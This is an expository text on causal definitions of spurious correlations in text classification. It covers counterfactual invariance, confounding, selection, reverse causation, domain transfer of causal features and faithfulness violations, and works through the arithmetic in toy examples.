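"Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations" proves that, if $Z$ is discrete, $X_Z^{\perp}$ can be defined so that a model is invariant to $Z$ if and only if its output depends only on $X_Z^{\perp}$.

In their example of causal prediction, a model predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will get. The text causes the votes because people read the review before they vote. The analyst wants the model to be invariant to the review's sentiment, but changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the prediction. If the topic of a review affects its helpfulness but doesn't depend on sentiment, the topic belongs to $X_Z^{\perp}$. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which helps readers more, so the level of detail belongs to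 $X_{Y \wedge Z}$. If readers don't care whether a review contains "great" or "bad" when they vote, those words belong to $X_Y^{\perp}$. The words can still predict the votes, for example if books get more positive reviews than other products and people who buy books click "helpful" more often.

In their example of anti-causal prediction, a model predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review. The rating comes first, and both it and the film's genre, $Z$, influence what the reviewer writes. A phrase like "a waste of two hours" probably depends only on the rating and belongs to $X_Z^{\perp}$. The name of a comedy actor who appears in good and bad films alike depends only on the genre and belongs to $X_Y^{\perp}$. But if Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies and in bad films of other genres, his name depends on both and belongs to $X_{Y \wedge Z}$. His name is then a collider,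 and among reviews that mention him, those of comedies have higher ratings.

An invariant model cannot use $X_{Y \wedge Z}$ even where it is useful. Veitch and colleagues illustrate this with a "text" that consists of a single number, which is 1 if $Y$ and $Z$ are both 1 and 0 otherwise. Whenever the text is 1, the label is 1, so a good model should use it. But when $Y = 1$, the text equals $Z$, so changing $Z$ changes the text. An invariant model must therefore give the same output for 0 and 1, and since these are the only possible texts, its output never changes. The text would have been a reliable clue in every data set with this structure, so invariance lowers accuracy here without making the model more robust.

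### Purely spurious associations

Nothing of this kind is lost when the association between $Y$ and $Z$ is what Veitch and colleagues call purely spurious:

$$Y \perp X \mid X_Z^{\perp}, Z$$

In words, once we know $Z$ and the part of the text that $Z$ does not influence, the rest of the text gives no further information about the label, so it is useful only as a clue to $Z$. The product reviews would violate this condition if the level of detail still predicted helpfulness after we knew the topic and the sentiment. Veitch and colleagues let the analyst decide whether such a remaining dependence is "spurious". For example, using genre to predict a film's rating may be reasonable for some purposes but not others.

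The formula does not guarantee that the label is invariant to $Z$. In one of their proofs, Veitch and colleagues consider a text identical to $Z$ and a label identical to the text. Once we know $Z$, the text adds no information about the label, so the formula holds. Yet changing $Z$ changes every label, so it would be absurd to call the association purely spurious. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a paper on a software library for making models robust to changes in the relation between a data source and the labels, restates a theorem by Veitch and colleagues with $Y(z) = Y(z')$ as an explicit condition, which excludes this case.

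### Changing one thing and nothing else

All these definitions require that one can change $Z$ and keep everything else fixed. Feder and colleagues doubt that this always makes sense for text, and give the example of turning a book review into a restaurant review while leaving "everything else" constant. Changing only the sentiment is difficult too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) used the language model GPT-4o to rewrite negative film reviews as positive ones. One reviewer "gave this movie a 2 instead of a 1" out of kindness and called it the worst movie. The rewritten review calls it the best movie but still gives it a 2.

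A similar dispute arises about fairness. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that supposing a Latina woman had not been Latina may make sense only if race is a biological attribute, because a socially constructed category cannot vary separately from its social context.

One reply is to read "everything else" less literally and, as Kusner and colleagues do, hold constant only what does not causally depend on the attribute. The score in the film review depends on the reviewer's opinion, so it should change too. This removes the contradiction, but it makes the correct edit depend on the causal model. Feder and colleagues give the example of converting a text from American to British English. "Colors" clearly becomes "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the country influences the text's content or only its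 spelling. Analysts who disagree about this will test a model on different texts.

In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl (2018) defends interventions that nobody can carry out in isolation. The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman had argued that the effect of obesity on mortality is not well defined, because dieting and exercise can lead to the same body mass index but different mortality. Pearl replies that $do(\text{obesity} = x)$ refers to a hypothetical minimal change rather than to any method of changing a person's weight. After this change, the rest of the body responds as it normally would. He compares obesity to gas pressure. People can change pressure only through temperature, volume or the amount of gas, but they still talk sensibly about how tyre pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride.

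This works well for pressure, which has a physical meaning of its own. It also seems to work for sentiment if $Z$ is the reviewer's attitude, which exists apart from the review. It is less convincing if $Z$ is a property of the wording, because $Z$ then consists of the words that are supposed to stay fixed.

*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses backtracking counterfactuals, which leave all causal mechanisms in place and suppose that earlier circumstances had been different. This avoids assuming that a social category can change separately from everything else. For a film review, one might imagine that the reviewer had seen a better film. The new review would be coherent, but it could differ from the original in ways that the change in sentiment did not cause, so comparing a model's outputs on the two reviews would not test invariance to sentiment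 alone.

*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) distinguishes two meanings of "the effect" of a property of the wording, such as humour. Humorous film scripts also tend to be more optimistic, so the natural effect of humour on readers includes some of the effect of optimism. The isolated effect is the difference in readers' responses to humorous and humourless texts when the rest of the text has the same distribution in both groups.

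The isolated effect requires overlap, which means that every version of the rest of the text must be possible both with and without the attribute. If the rest of a review includes "I want my money back", a positive version is hard to imagine. Lin and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable in practice because any usable description of the rest leaves something out. They treat the amount of detail as a trade-off, since leaving out something relevant can bias the estimate, while adding detail makes overlap worse. In practice, "everything else" therefore means whatever the chosen description covers.

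Reber and colleagues accept that rewriting also changes other things and try to cancel out the errors. They study how much an attribute such as sentiment affects the score that a reward model gives a language model's answer. Suppose a negative answer with typos scores 5, positive sentiment adds 1 point, and correct spelling adds 2. A language model asked to make the answer positive also corrects the typos, which raises the score to 8 and makes sentiment appear to be worth 3 points. Reber and colleagues therefore have the language model rewrite the new answer as a negative one and compare the two rewrites. The typos stay corrected, so the second rewrite scores 7, and the difference from 8 is the true effect of 1 point.

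They prove that this gives the correct average effect if the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of rewriting and their effect on the score adds to that of the attribute. They offer these conditions only to show that the method can work in some situations. They also accept that some ambiguity is unavoidable, since giving the language model a different instruction can amount to changing a different attribute. Because the method estimates an average, a result of zero would not show that a reward model is invariant.

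## How a feature can predict a label it does not affect

The word "pizza" predicted positive reviews, although replacing it would not have changed any review's label. A feature can predict a label it does not affect when something else influences both, when the data was selected in a way that links them, or when the label influences the feature.

### Confounding

In Eisenstein's model of short reviews, a grammar generates the text by applying rules at random with fixed probabilities. The first rule chooses a dish and a sentiment together:

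| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | $(1+\alpha)/4$ | $(1-\alpha)/4$ |
| Sushi | $(1-\alpha)/4$ | $(1+\alpha)/4$ |

The parameter $\alpha$ lies between −1 and 1 and controls how strongly pizza goes with praise. Later rules turn the two choices into words, so "pizza" and "positive" might become "the pizza was delicious". Eisenstein lets the words match the choices most of the time, but the arithmetic is easier if they always match. Half of the reviews are then about pizza, and

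$$P(Y = \text{positive} \mid X_1 = \text{pizza}) = \frac{(1+\alpha)/4}{1/2} = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$, 80% of the pizza reviews and 20% of the sushi reviews are positive. Now suppose somebody changes the dish to pizza in every review. The label doesn't depend on the dish, so half of the reviews are still positive:

$$P(Y = \text{positive} \mid do(X_1 = \text{pizza})) = P(Y = \text{positive} \mid do(X_1 = \text{sushi})) = 0.5$$

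The confounder is the random choice in the first rule, which determines both the dish and the words that express the sentiment.

A program that uses only the dish would learn to predict "positive" for pizza and "negative" for sushi, and it would be right 80% of the time. Among reviewers with $\alpha = -0.6$, who prefer sushi, it would be right 20% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A program that works out the sentiment from the rest of the sentence would do equally well in both groups.

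Setting $\alpha = 0$ makes the dish uninformative, but "delicious" can still predict a positive label because it helps to determine the label. (How well it does so depends on how often people negate it, which other rules in the grammar control.)

### Selection

Pearl's two coins became dependent once a witness had reported at least one tail. Selection has the same effect if we toss two fair coins many times and record only the tosses with at least one head. With one coin as the feature and the other as the label, the recorded tosses are of three equally common kinds:

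| Feature | Label | Share of recorded tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 1/3 |
| Heads | Tails | 1/3 |
| Tails | Heads | 1/3 |

The feature coin now predicts the label coin, although turning it over does nothing to the label coin.

Veitch and colleagues give the realistic example of a data set that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies get that many, but only excellent horror films do. If half of the films in each genre are good and, for simplicity, the data set contains all romantic comedies, all good horror films and no bad horror films, we get the table above, with "horror" for tails on the feature coin and "good" for heads on the label coin. A program trained on these data would predict with certainty that every horror film is good. On all films, it would be wrong about half of the horror films.

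If we turn over feature coins after recording the tosses, the share of heads among the labels stays at 2/3. If we instead set every feature coin to tails before deciding which tosses to record, we record only tosses whose label is heads, so the share rises to 100%. No label has changed, but we have recorded different tosses. Someone who compared only the recorded tosses would wrongly conclude that the feature affects the label. Label invariance avoids this mistake because it compares the labels each toss would have had under each feature value, whether or not we record the toss.

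### Reverse causation

Now suppose that 10% of people have a disease, that 90% of those who have it show a symptom, and that 10% of healthy people show the symptom too. Among 1,000 people, 100 have the disease and 90 of them show the symptom. Another 90 people show it without having the disease. So

$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{symptom}) = \frac{90}{90 + 90} = 0.5$$

Overall, 10% of people have the disease, compared with 50% of people with the symptom and about 1.2% (10/820) of people without the symptom. But if everybody were given the symptom, for example with a cream that causes the same rash, 10% of people would still have the disease. The same would be true if everybody's rash were cured.

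The symptom is therefore as informative and as label-invariant as "pizza" in the first example, yet nobody would call its correlation with the disease spurious, since doctors routinely diagnose people from their symptoms. So label invariance isn't enough to make an informative feature spurious. Simon defines a spurious correlation as one without a direct causal link. His definition handles this case correctly because the disease directly causes the symptom.

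Eisenstein's reversed question for labels that cause the text, whether the feature would change if the label did, solves this problem. Written out, the condition for invariance is

$$P(X_1 \mid do(Y = y), Z) = P(X_1 \mid do(Y = y'), Z)$$

where $Z$ is what the review is about. The symptom violates the corresponding condition without $Z$, because its probability is 0.9 if we give people the disease and 0.1 if we prevent it. "Pizza" satisfies the condition, since people who review a pizza will mention pizza whether they liked it or not. "Amazing" violates it, because someone who disliked the pizza would have chosen another word. The restated definition thus counts only "pizza" as spurious, as it should.

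Eisenstein mentions this version in an aside and leaves its relation to UIF for later work. This version is weaker than the original definition because it compares probabilities rather than single cases. One could avoid choosing between the two versions by calling a correlation spurious only if neither variable affects the other. Apart from chance, the only remaining sources of such a correlation are confounding and selection, which is close to what Simon meant.

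### Whether the text or the label comes first

Choosing between the two versions requires knowing whether the text causes the label. Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, propose looking at how people collected the data. If somebody produced the label from an existing text, the text is the cause. So summarising an article and marking a sentence's grammatical structure are causal prediction, while guessing an attribute of the author from a text is anti-causal.

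The same task can be causal or anti-causal, depending on how its data was produced. For SQuAD, people wrote questions to fit existing passages, so a program that answers the questions predicts a cause from its effect, which is anti-causal. For Natural Questions, people looked for answers to existing search queries, so the program predicts an effect from its cause. Detecting a writer's intention is anti-causal if the writers stated their intentions before writing, but causal if other people read the texts and labelled them.

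Jin and colleagues classify the sentiment of reviews as anti-causal because the writer's opinion leads to the text. In Eisenstein's model, the text causes the label, but Eisenstein calls the distinction "somewhat vexed" and accepts that it could be seen either way. The disagreement is partly about which label one means. If a reviewer writes "amazing" and an annotator then marks the review as positive, the word is an effect of the reviewer's opinion and a cause of the annotator's label. Many data sets use the star rating instead. Lyu and Jin (2023) point out in *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts* that a reviewer can choose the stars first and then justify them, or describe the experience first and then weigh the good and bad points.

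Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to find out whether the text or the star rating came first in existing reviews. They relied on the peak-end rule, a finding from psychology that people's quick judgements of an experience depend mostly on its most intense moment and its end. A program scored the sentiment of each sentence from 1 to 5. If the star rating was closer to the average score of all sentences, they assumed that the text had led to the rating. If it was closer to the average of the most intense sentence and the last one, they assumed that the rating had come first. By this measure, the text came first in 56% of the Yelp reviews, 54% of the Amazon reviews and 39% of the app reviews.

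These percentages are weak evidence, because nobody knows how the reviewers proceeded and the method depends heavily on the sentence scores. In one four-star restaurant review, the sentences score 4.57, 4.67, 4.53, 4.20 and 1.60. Their average is 3.9, close to the four stars, while the average of the peak and the end is 3.1, so by this method the review came first. But in the last sentence the reviewer advises asking for two dipping sauces "because one just won't do", which sounds more like praise than a complaint deserving 1.60. Even so, large collections of reviews probably contain both kinds.

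The causal direction often doesn't affect whether a single word counts as invariant. "Pizza" is invariant under both versions of the definition and "amazing" under neither, as long as each version is applied to data it fits.

### From non-causal to unreliable

Calling a correlation non-causal is a criticism mainly because people expect such correlations to fail on new data. Eisenstein justifies this expectation with the principle of sparse mechanism shift, which *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) states as a hypothesis. A structural causal model with independent noise terms splits the joint distribution into one factor for each variable:

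$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(X_i \mid PA_i)$$

Here $PA_i$ stands for the direct causes of $X_i$, so each factor describes one mechanism. The hypothesis is that a small change in the distribution usually affects only a few of these factors. If the factorization ignores the causal order, the same change tends to affect many factors.

Suppose that in a second town only 1% of people have the disease, which still produces the symptom in the same way.

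| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| $P(\text{disease})$ | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| $P(\text{symptom} \mid \text{disease})$ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| $P(\text{symptom} \mid \text{no disease})$ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $P(\text{symptom})$ | 0.18 | 0.108 |
| $P(\text{disease} \mid \text{symptom})$ | 0.50 | 0.083 |

Only the prevalence of the disease differs between the two towns, but this changes both the frequency of the symptom and the probability of disease given the symptom. A program trained to diagnose people in the first town would be far too confident in the second, even though the correlation it uses is not spurious. *Learning Robust Models Using The Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2020) recommends using an effect of the label, such as an instrument reading, if its relation to the label is the same everywhere. The two towns show that an instrument can work identically in both places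 while the same reading implies a different probability of the label in each.

Eisenstein applies the hypothesis to language using the linguist Douglas Biber's argument that the frequency of a construction varies between kinds of text, while categorical facts about the language are mostly stable. Here $\alpha$ is such a frequency, and that "delicious" is praise is a categorical fact about vocabulary, so we should expect $\alpha$ to change first.

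Researchers usually assume how often mechanisms change one at a time, although this is an empirical question. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) assumes that any given mechanism differs between two settings with a probability below one half. It adds that hidden confounders and selection can make the observed changes differ from the changes in the underlying mechanisms. Jin and colleagues mention that two mechanisms are not independent when someone knows who will answer their question, as in a classroom, and may adapt it to that person.

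Some variables cannot change separately. In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) give the example of the hours a person spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else. These always add up to 24, so nobody can exercise more without spending less time on something else. When it is unclear what counts as an intervention, they propose starting with a set of elementary actions and defining the causal structure so that each action changes only one mechanism. The principle is then true by definition, but one has to decide which actions are elementary.

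Another gap in the argument is that sparse mechanism shift limits how many mechanisms change, not which ones, so a non-causal correlation can last if the mechanisms behind it rarely change. The tide and the brightness of the night were one example. The eye colours of siblings are another, since siblings inherit genes from the same parents in every population. *Feature salience* (2026) makes the same point about confounding in general. If both effects of the common cause are stable natural processes, a model that uses the resulting correlation may work well in new populations. But a model that relies on a photographer's watermark can fail as soon as the photographer changes the design.

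Causal relations can also fail to carry over from one setting to another. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, cite studies in which smaller classes improved learning in Tennessee but much less in California. They also cite Cartwright, who argues that causal regularities often hold in a narrower range of circumstances than people think.

Some researchers therefore define spuriousness by instability, without reference to causation. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) calls a feature stable if the probability of the label given the feature is the same in every environment, and unstable or "spurious" otherwise. By this definition, "pizza" is spurious if $\alpha$ varies, a sibling's eye colour may not be spurious, and the symptom becomes spurious once the prevalence changes. Calling the symptom spurious is odd, but it makes sense if the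 aim is to find features that a program can use everywhere without adjustment. The paper also argues against simply discarding unstable features, because a model that has stable features can sometimes use predictions based on them to learn how an unstable feature relates to the label in a new environment.

### Whether causal features transfer better

Nastl and Hardt tested whether causal features make predictions more reliable, using 16 prediction tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they used published research and expert advice to select the features that clearly influence the label. They then trained models on data from some groups or places and tested them on data from others.

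In the diabetes task, the groups differed by race. Nastl and Hardt classified 4 of the 25 features as causal, including sex and education. A wider set of 17 "arguably causal" features also included obesity, which raises the risk of diabetes but can also result from insulin treatment. Another six, such as high blood pressure, were probably effects of diabetes.

Models that used all the features were the most accurate on the new groups in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. The arguably causal features came second and the causal ones last. Accuracy fell at least as much with the causal features as with the full set, except in one task where the causal model predicted the most common label. In each of the five tasks with features that were likely effects of the label, adding these to the causal features improved accuracy on the new groups.

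The causal features were at a disadvantage in this test because there were so few of them. In two hospital tasks they were 5 of the 7,491 features, and in 7 of the 16 tasks the causal models mostly predicted the most common label. This disadvantage matters less for the practical question of whether to discard the other features, which in these tasks were clearly worth keeping. Nastl and Hardt found only one exception, in a task of predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Leaving out a feature improved transfer there, but that feature was the skill the question tested, which is about as clear a cause as any in the study.

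Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that Nastl and Hardt's study had not tested the theory properly. They examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps between the two kinds of model. Many features that the study had classified as causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, were among those whose relation to the label changed most between places. For many non-causal features, this relation hardly changed. Since causal mechanisms should be stable, Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the classification was wrong or unobserved confounders were present.

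The point about confounders is fair, since the theory guarantees stability only if one observes all the direct causes. But if a change in a feature's relation to the label is enough to show that the feature wasn't properly causal, no data could show that causal features are unreliable.

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation, which is easiest to follow in a simplified form. Let the label be $y = x + s\,r + \text{noise}$, where $x$, $r$ and the noise are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. In the training data $s = 1$. A model that uses both features learns to predict $x + r$, and a model that uses only $x$ predicts $x$. Their average squared errors on new data are

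$$\text{both features: } (1-s)^2 + 1 \qquad\qquad \text{only } x\text{: } s^2 + 1$$

If nothing changes, the model that uses both features has an error of 1 and the model that ignores $r$ has an error of 2. If the relation between $r$ and the label reverses ($s = -1$), the errors are 5 and 2. The models do equally well at $s = 0.5$, so ignoring $r$ is better only if the relation loses more than half its strength. This would explain Nastl and Hardt's results if the relations of most non-causal features to the label changed only moderately in their data. However, the formula computes $y$ from $r$, so as a structural equation it makes $r$ a cause with an unstable effect, although Machlanski and colleagues call $r$ non-causal. The simulation is therefore evidence for using stable features, whether or not they are causal.

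Other results favour causal information. Jin and colleagues reviewed more than 30 published results on adapting language models to new kinds of text. The results were consistent with their prediction that adaptation is easier for causal than for anti-causal tasks. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) tried to predict whether a language model would answer correctly from features of its internal computation. On unfamiliar inputs, features that contributed causally to the answer were more reliable predictors than other features. The causal structure is also easier to check in a network than in a survey, because researchers can intervene on the network's internal values.

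*CAFE* (2026) describes a system that uses an approximate causal graph to construct new features for tables of data. When the researchers artificially changed the inputs, the system's accuracy fell about a quarter to a third as much as that of the best correlation-based systems. They had designed these changes to leave the causal mechanisms intact, so a causal method was expected to do better. More informative tests used real changes between US states and between 2014 and 2018, where the system kept 91% to 95% of its performance. In two of three such tests, a correlation-based system did worse than the original features alone. This is evidence for using causal knowledge to guide feature construction, which is compatible with Nastl and Hardt's finding that non-causal features should not be thrown away.

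Recent theory also moves away from using only causes to predict. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) consider predicting skin cancer in a new group of patients with a different range of skin tones. One symptom looks different in the new group, while another may not. If the second symptom is unaffected, a model can safely combine it with the causes of the disease and will probably predict better than from the causes alone. Including the causes solves the problem of the two towns, because a model given people's sun exposure can adjust for cancer being more common in one town.

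Doctors who don't know whether the second symptom is unaffected can check with some diagnosed patients from the new group. For linear models, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the difference in prediction error between the candidate sets of features, so a difference one tenth as large requires about ten times as many patients. Large changes between the groups tend to produce large differences in error, so causal knowledge helps most when the new group is very unlike the old one.

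A correlation can also weaken because people respond to a model that uses it. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, imagine a car insurer that sets premiums from a car's colour and its number of safety features, both of which correlate with claims. Customers can pay less by adding safety features or by choosing a different colour, but only the safety features make a claim less likely. Once customers know that colour affects the premium and choose colours to lower it, the correlation between colour and claims weakens.

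Using only causes would prevent this kind of gaming, but Kühne and colleagues show that an insurer can often do better. They study a larger set of features, the stable blanket, which can also include effects of the label that customers cannot manipulate. For two common types of customer objective, they prove that predictions from this set are at least as good as those from the direct causes alone.

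## How a feature can affect a label it does not predict

The word "pizza" predicted a label that it did not affect. A feature can also affect a label without predicting it on its own. This happens when the feature has opposite effects in different texts and they cancel out, or when a confounder cancels out an effect that is the same in every text.

### Words that reverse each other

The later rules of Eisenstein's grammar put the sentiment into words. After the dish comes a copula, which is a linking verb such as "was" or "wasn't", and then an adjective such as "delicious" or "disappointing". Let $\beta_+$ be the probability that a positive review uses "was", and $\beta_-$ the same probability for a negative review. If these are the only words available, 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, divide as follows:

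| | was delicious (positive) | wasn't disappointing (positive) | was disappointing (negative) | wasn't delicious (negative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta_+ = 0.9$, $\beta_- = 0.8$ | 450 | 50 | 400 | 100 |
| $\beta_+ = \beta_- = 0.5$ | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

In the first row, 850 reviews contain "was", and 450 of them are positive. The same calculation for each word gives

$$P(+ \mid \text{was}) = \frac{450}{850} \approx 0.53, \qquad P(+ \mid \text{wasn't}) = \frac{50}{150} \approx 0.33$$

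$$P(+ \mid \text{delicious}) = \frac{450}{550} \approx 0.82, \qquad P(+ \mid \text{disappointing}) = \frac{50}{450} \approx 0.11$$

The adjective predicts the label well, while the choice between "was" and "wasn't" is only a weak predictor. "Wasn't" predicts a negative label only because unhappy reviewers in this data use negation twice as often as happy ones.

In the second row, all four probabilities are 0.5, so neither word alone predicts the label. Together they determine it, since "was delicious" is always positive and "wasn't delicious" is always negative. UIF therefore holds for both words, but the label is not invariant to either, because changing either word flips the label of every review.

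As with the bet on a coin flip, the average effect is zero. If somebody changed the copula to "wasn't" in all 1,000 reviews, half would still be positive.

In the first row, 550 of the 1,000 reviews contain "delicious". If every review used "was", these 550 would be positive, and if every review used "wasn't", the other 450 would be positive. The average effect of the copula is therefore 10 percentage points, even though changing it flips every label. In this grammar, a word is uninformative exactly when its average effect is zero, which for the copula requires "delicious" to appear in half of all reviews.

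In terms of the two probabilities, the conditions are

$$\text{copula uninformative: } \beta_+ = \beta_- \qquad\qquad \text{adjective uninformative: } \beta_+ = 1 - \beta_-$$

Both hold only if $\beta_+ = \beta_- = 1/2$. The condition for the copula requires people to negate equally often in positive and negative reviews, which is at least conceivable. The condition for the adjective is much stranger, because it doesn't match how people usually say they dislike their food. If 90% of happy reviewers write "was delicious", then 90% of unhappy ones must write "wasn't delicious" and only 10% "was disappointing".

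Eisenstein also points out that the two conditions treat the copula and the adjective alike. Researchers often want to remove the correlation between negation and a label while keeping the one between "delicious" and praise. But one can sample reviews to make either word uninformative, and the label depends on both, so neither UIF nor counterfactual invariance justifies singling out negation. Eisenstein suggests that one might find a justification by considering many tasks at once and preferring each feature to be directly informative about only a few labels. "Delicious" would presumably be directly informative about fewer labels than "wasn't", which can reverse statements about anything.

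### An effect hidden by a confounder

Suppose that doctors give larger doses of a drug to sicker patients. Let U be the severity of the illness, X the dose and Y the patient's recovery, each measured in suitable units relative to its average:

$$X := U + N, \qquad Y := X - 2U + M$$

U, N and M are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $Y = N - U + M$, and so

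$$\operatorname{Cov}(X, Y) = \operatorname{Var}(N) - \operatorname{Var}(U) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

Since X and Y are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes them independent. A patient's dose therefore does not help predict their recovery, and the drug would look useless in a hospital's records.

But under $do(X = x)$, recovery is $x - 2U + M$, which averages $x$. Raising the dose by one unit raises every patient's recovery by one unit. In the records, a patient who received one more unit of the drug is on average half a unit sicker, because severity accounts for half of the variance in doses. That extra severity lowers recovery by one unit, which offsets the benefit of the extra dose.

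The copula's effects cancelled out across reviews, but this drug helps every patient equally, so a randomised trial would detect its effect. Comparing equally sick patients would also detect it, if the hospital had recorded severity. Data on doses and recoveries alone would not reveal the effect, however much was collected.

Two causal paths can also cancel without any confounder. *When Dependence Disappears* recounts a well-known example in which birth control pills directly increase the risk of thrombosis (a blood clot) but also reduce it by preventing pregnancy, which also increases the risk. Suppose the pill itself adds 1 case per 1,000 women, pregnancy adds 2 per 1,000, and the pill lowers the probability of pregnancy by 50 percentage points. The pill then prevents as many cases as it causes. Even a randomised trial would show no overall effect, although some women would have a clot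 only if they took the pill and others only if they didn't.

### The case for ignoring exact balance

All these examples violate faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it. The grammar's graph has an arrow from the copula to the label, so it does not imply that the two are independent. Their independence results from setting $\beta_+ = \beta_- = 1/2$.

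*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) studies faithfulness violations with the same structure as the balanced grammar. In these violations, the outcome is the exclusive or of two fair coins, plus some noise. The paper proposes a weaker assumption under which researchers can sometimes detect them. In the grammar, testing both words together easily reveals the violation, because the pair predicts the label perfectly. With longer texts, researchers would have to know which combinations of words to test.

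Meek's *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (1995) gives the usual reason for not worrying about such cases. In a causal graph without cycles, an independence that the graph does not imply holds only if the probabilities attached to the graph satisfy some polynomial equation, such as $\beta_+ - \beta_- = 0$. In the square of possible pairs $(\beta_+, \beta_-)$, this equation describes a diagonal line, which has no area. The condition for the adjective describes the other diagonal, and the two cross at (1/2, 1/2).

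The same reasoning works with more parameters, where the solutions form a set with no volume, or "measure zero". A graph allows only finitely many independences, so all the exceptions together still have measure zero, and parameters drawn from any smooth distribution give an unfaithful model with probability zero. Meek proved this for discrete variables and reproved an earlier result for linear Gaussian ones.

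Boeken, Forré and Mooij extended the result to much wider classes of models in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024), though in a slightly different sense. An arbitrarily small change can make any unfaithful model faithful, while a faithful model stays faithful under every sufficiently small change. They note that a set can be small in this sense and still have positive measure, so the two kinds of result don't always coincide.

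Whether a set of models has measure zero depends on what we draw from at random. Among all models with an arrow from the feature to the label, those with the independence have measure zero. Fawkes and Evans use the same kind of argument to show that, among discrete causal models that already satisfy the independences required by label invariance, those in which the label really is invariant also have measure zero. So we can infer from an independence that a feature has no effect only if we already think there is a real chance that the arrow is absent. That is often reasonable (few people would expect the dish to affect the sentiment), but it is an assumption about the subject and doesn't follow from the theorem.

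### Balance that somebody maintains

The argument from random parameters is weakest when somebody chose the parameters. People who build language data sets often balance them on purpose, and a designer who follows UIF aims for exactly the point (1/2, 1/2), which a random draw would never hit. The word "wasn't" is uninformative in the resulting data, but that does not mean a program can ignore it.

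Control systems also maintain balance. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller that works like a thermostat. Let P be the room's deviation from the desired temperature, O the output of the heating, and D all other influences on the temperature, such as the weather:

$$\frac{dO}{dt} = -kP, \qquad P = O + D$$

The heating rises while the room is too cold and falls while it is too warm, at a speed set by $k$. In a 1,000-second simulation, the temperature had a correlation of 0.002 with the heating and 0.043 with the other influences. Correlations below about 0.05 were indistinguishable from zero, so the temperature did not visibly correlate with either of its two direct causes. The heating and the other influences had a correlation of −0.999, although they were connected only through the temperature.

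These results don't depend on a particular choice of $k$. The first equation makes the temperature proportional to the rate at which the heating changes, and Kennaway proves that, over a long time, a bounded quantity is uncorrelated with its own rate of change. A better thermostat also makes the weather's influence harder to detect, because its purpose is to keep that influence out of the room. Putting a candle next to the thermostat would make the rest of the room colder.

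Meek's theorem does not cover this example, because the heating and the temperature affect each other, which creates a cycle in the graph. Boeken and colleagues leave open whether models with cycles are typically faithful. Zero correlation is also weaker than independence, and frequent enough measurements could reveal how the heating responds. But someone with only occasional readings would be unlikely to find the causal structure.

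Such systems are common in living things, which keep their temperature and many other quantities nearly constant. *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* argues that evolved mechanisms for maintaining equilibrium are highly likely to violate faithfulness. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, agrees that such violations are widespread and that the traditional defences don't cover them, but thinks they don't prevent causal inference, because models at different time scales can still represent the system correctly. This helps someone who can choose how often to measure more than someone who receives a finished data set.

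A filter that rejects new examples whenever a word starts to predict a label keeps the correlation between the word and the label near zero, no matter how strongly the word affects the label.

### Near-cancellation in finite samples

Approximate balance can also cause trouble. Meek remarked that the interesting problems in learning from data involve near violations of faithfulness. The two diagonals in the square of $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$ have no area. If we also count the points where the use of "was", or of "delicious", differs by less than five percentage points between positive and negative reviews, the diagonals become strips that cover 19% of the square.

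Whether a small imbalance is visible depends on the amount of data. With $\beta_+ = 0.50$ and $\beta_- = 0.52$, 10,000 reviews would contain "was" about 5,100 times, 49% of them in positive reviews. The artifact test of Gardner and colleagues would give a $z$ of about −1.4, far from their threshold of 4.96, although changing the word would flip all 10,000 labels.

Confounding can also hide an effect when it only approximately cancels it. If severity lowered recovery by 1.9 units instead of 2, the drug would still raise recovery by one unit per dose, but the correlation between dose and recovery would be about 0.04. Chance typically produces correlations of that size in a sample of 500 patients, so most studies that size would not detect it.

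Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, studied how common this is in linear models with coefficients between −1 and 1. They counted a model as a near violation if any correlation that the graph allows to differ from zero was within some threshold of zero. Such models can make up a surprisingly large share even with 10 variables, each connected to two others on average, and a threshold of 0.01. One reason is that many correlations might come close to zero. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and each pair's correlation can be conditioned on any of 256 sets of the other variables, which gives up to 11,520 correlations.

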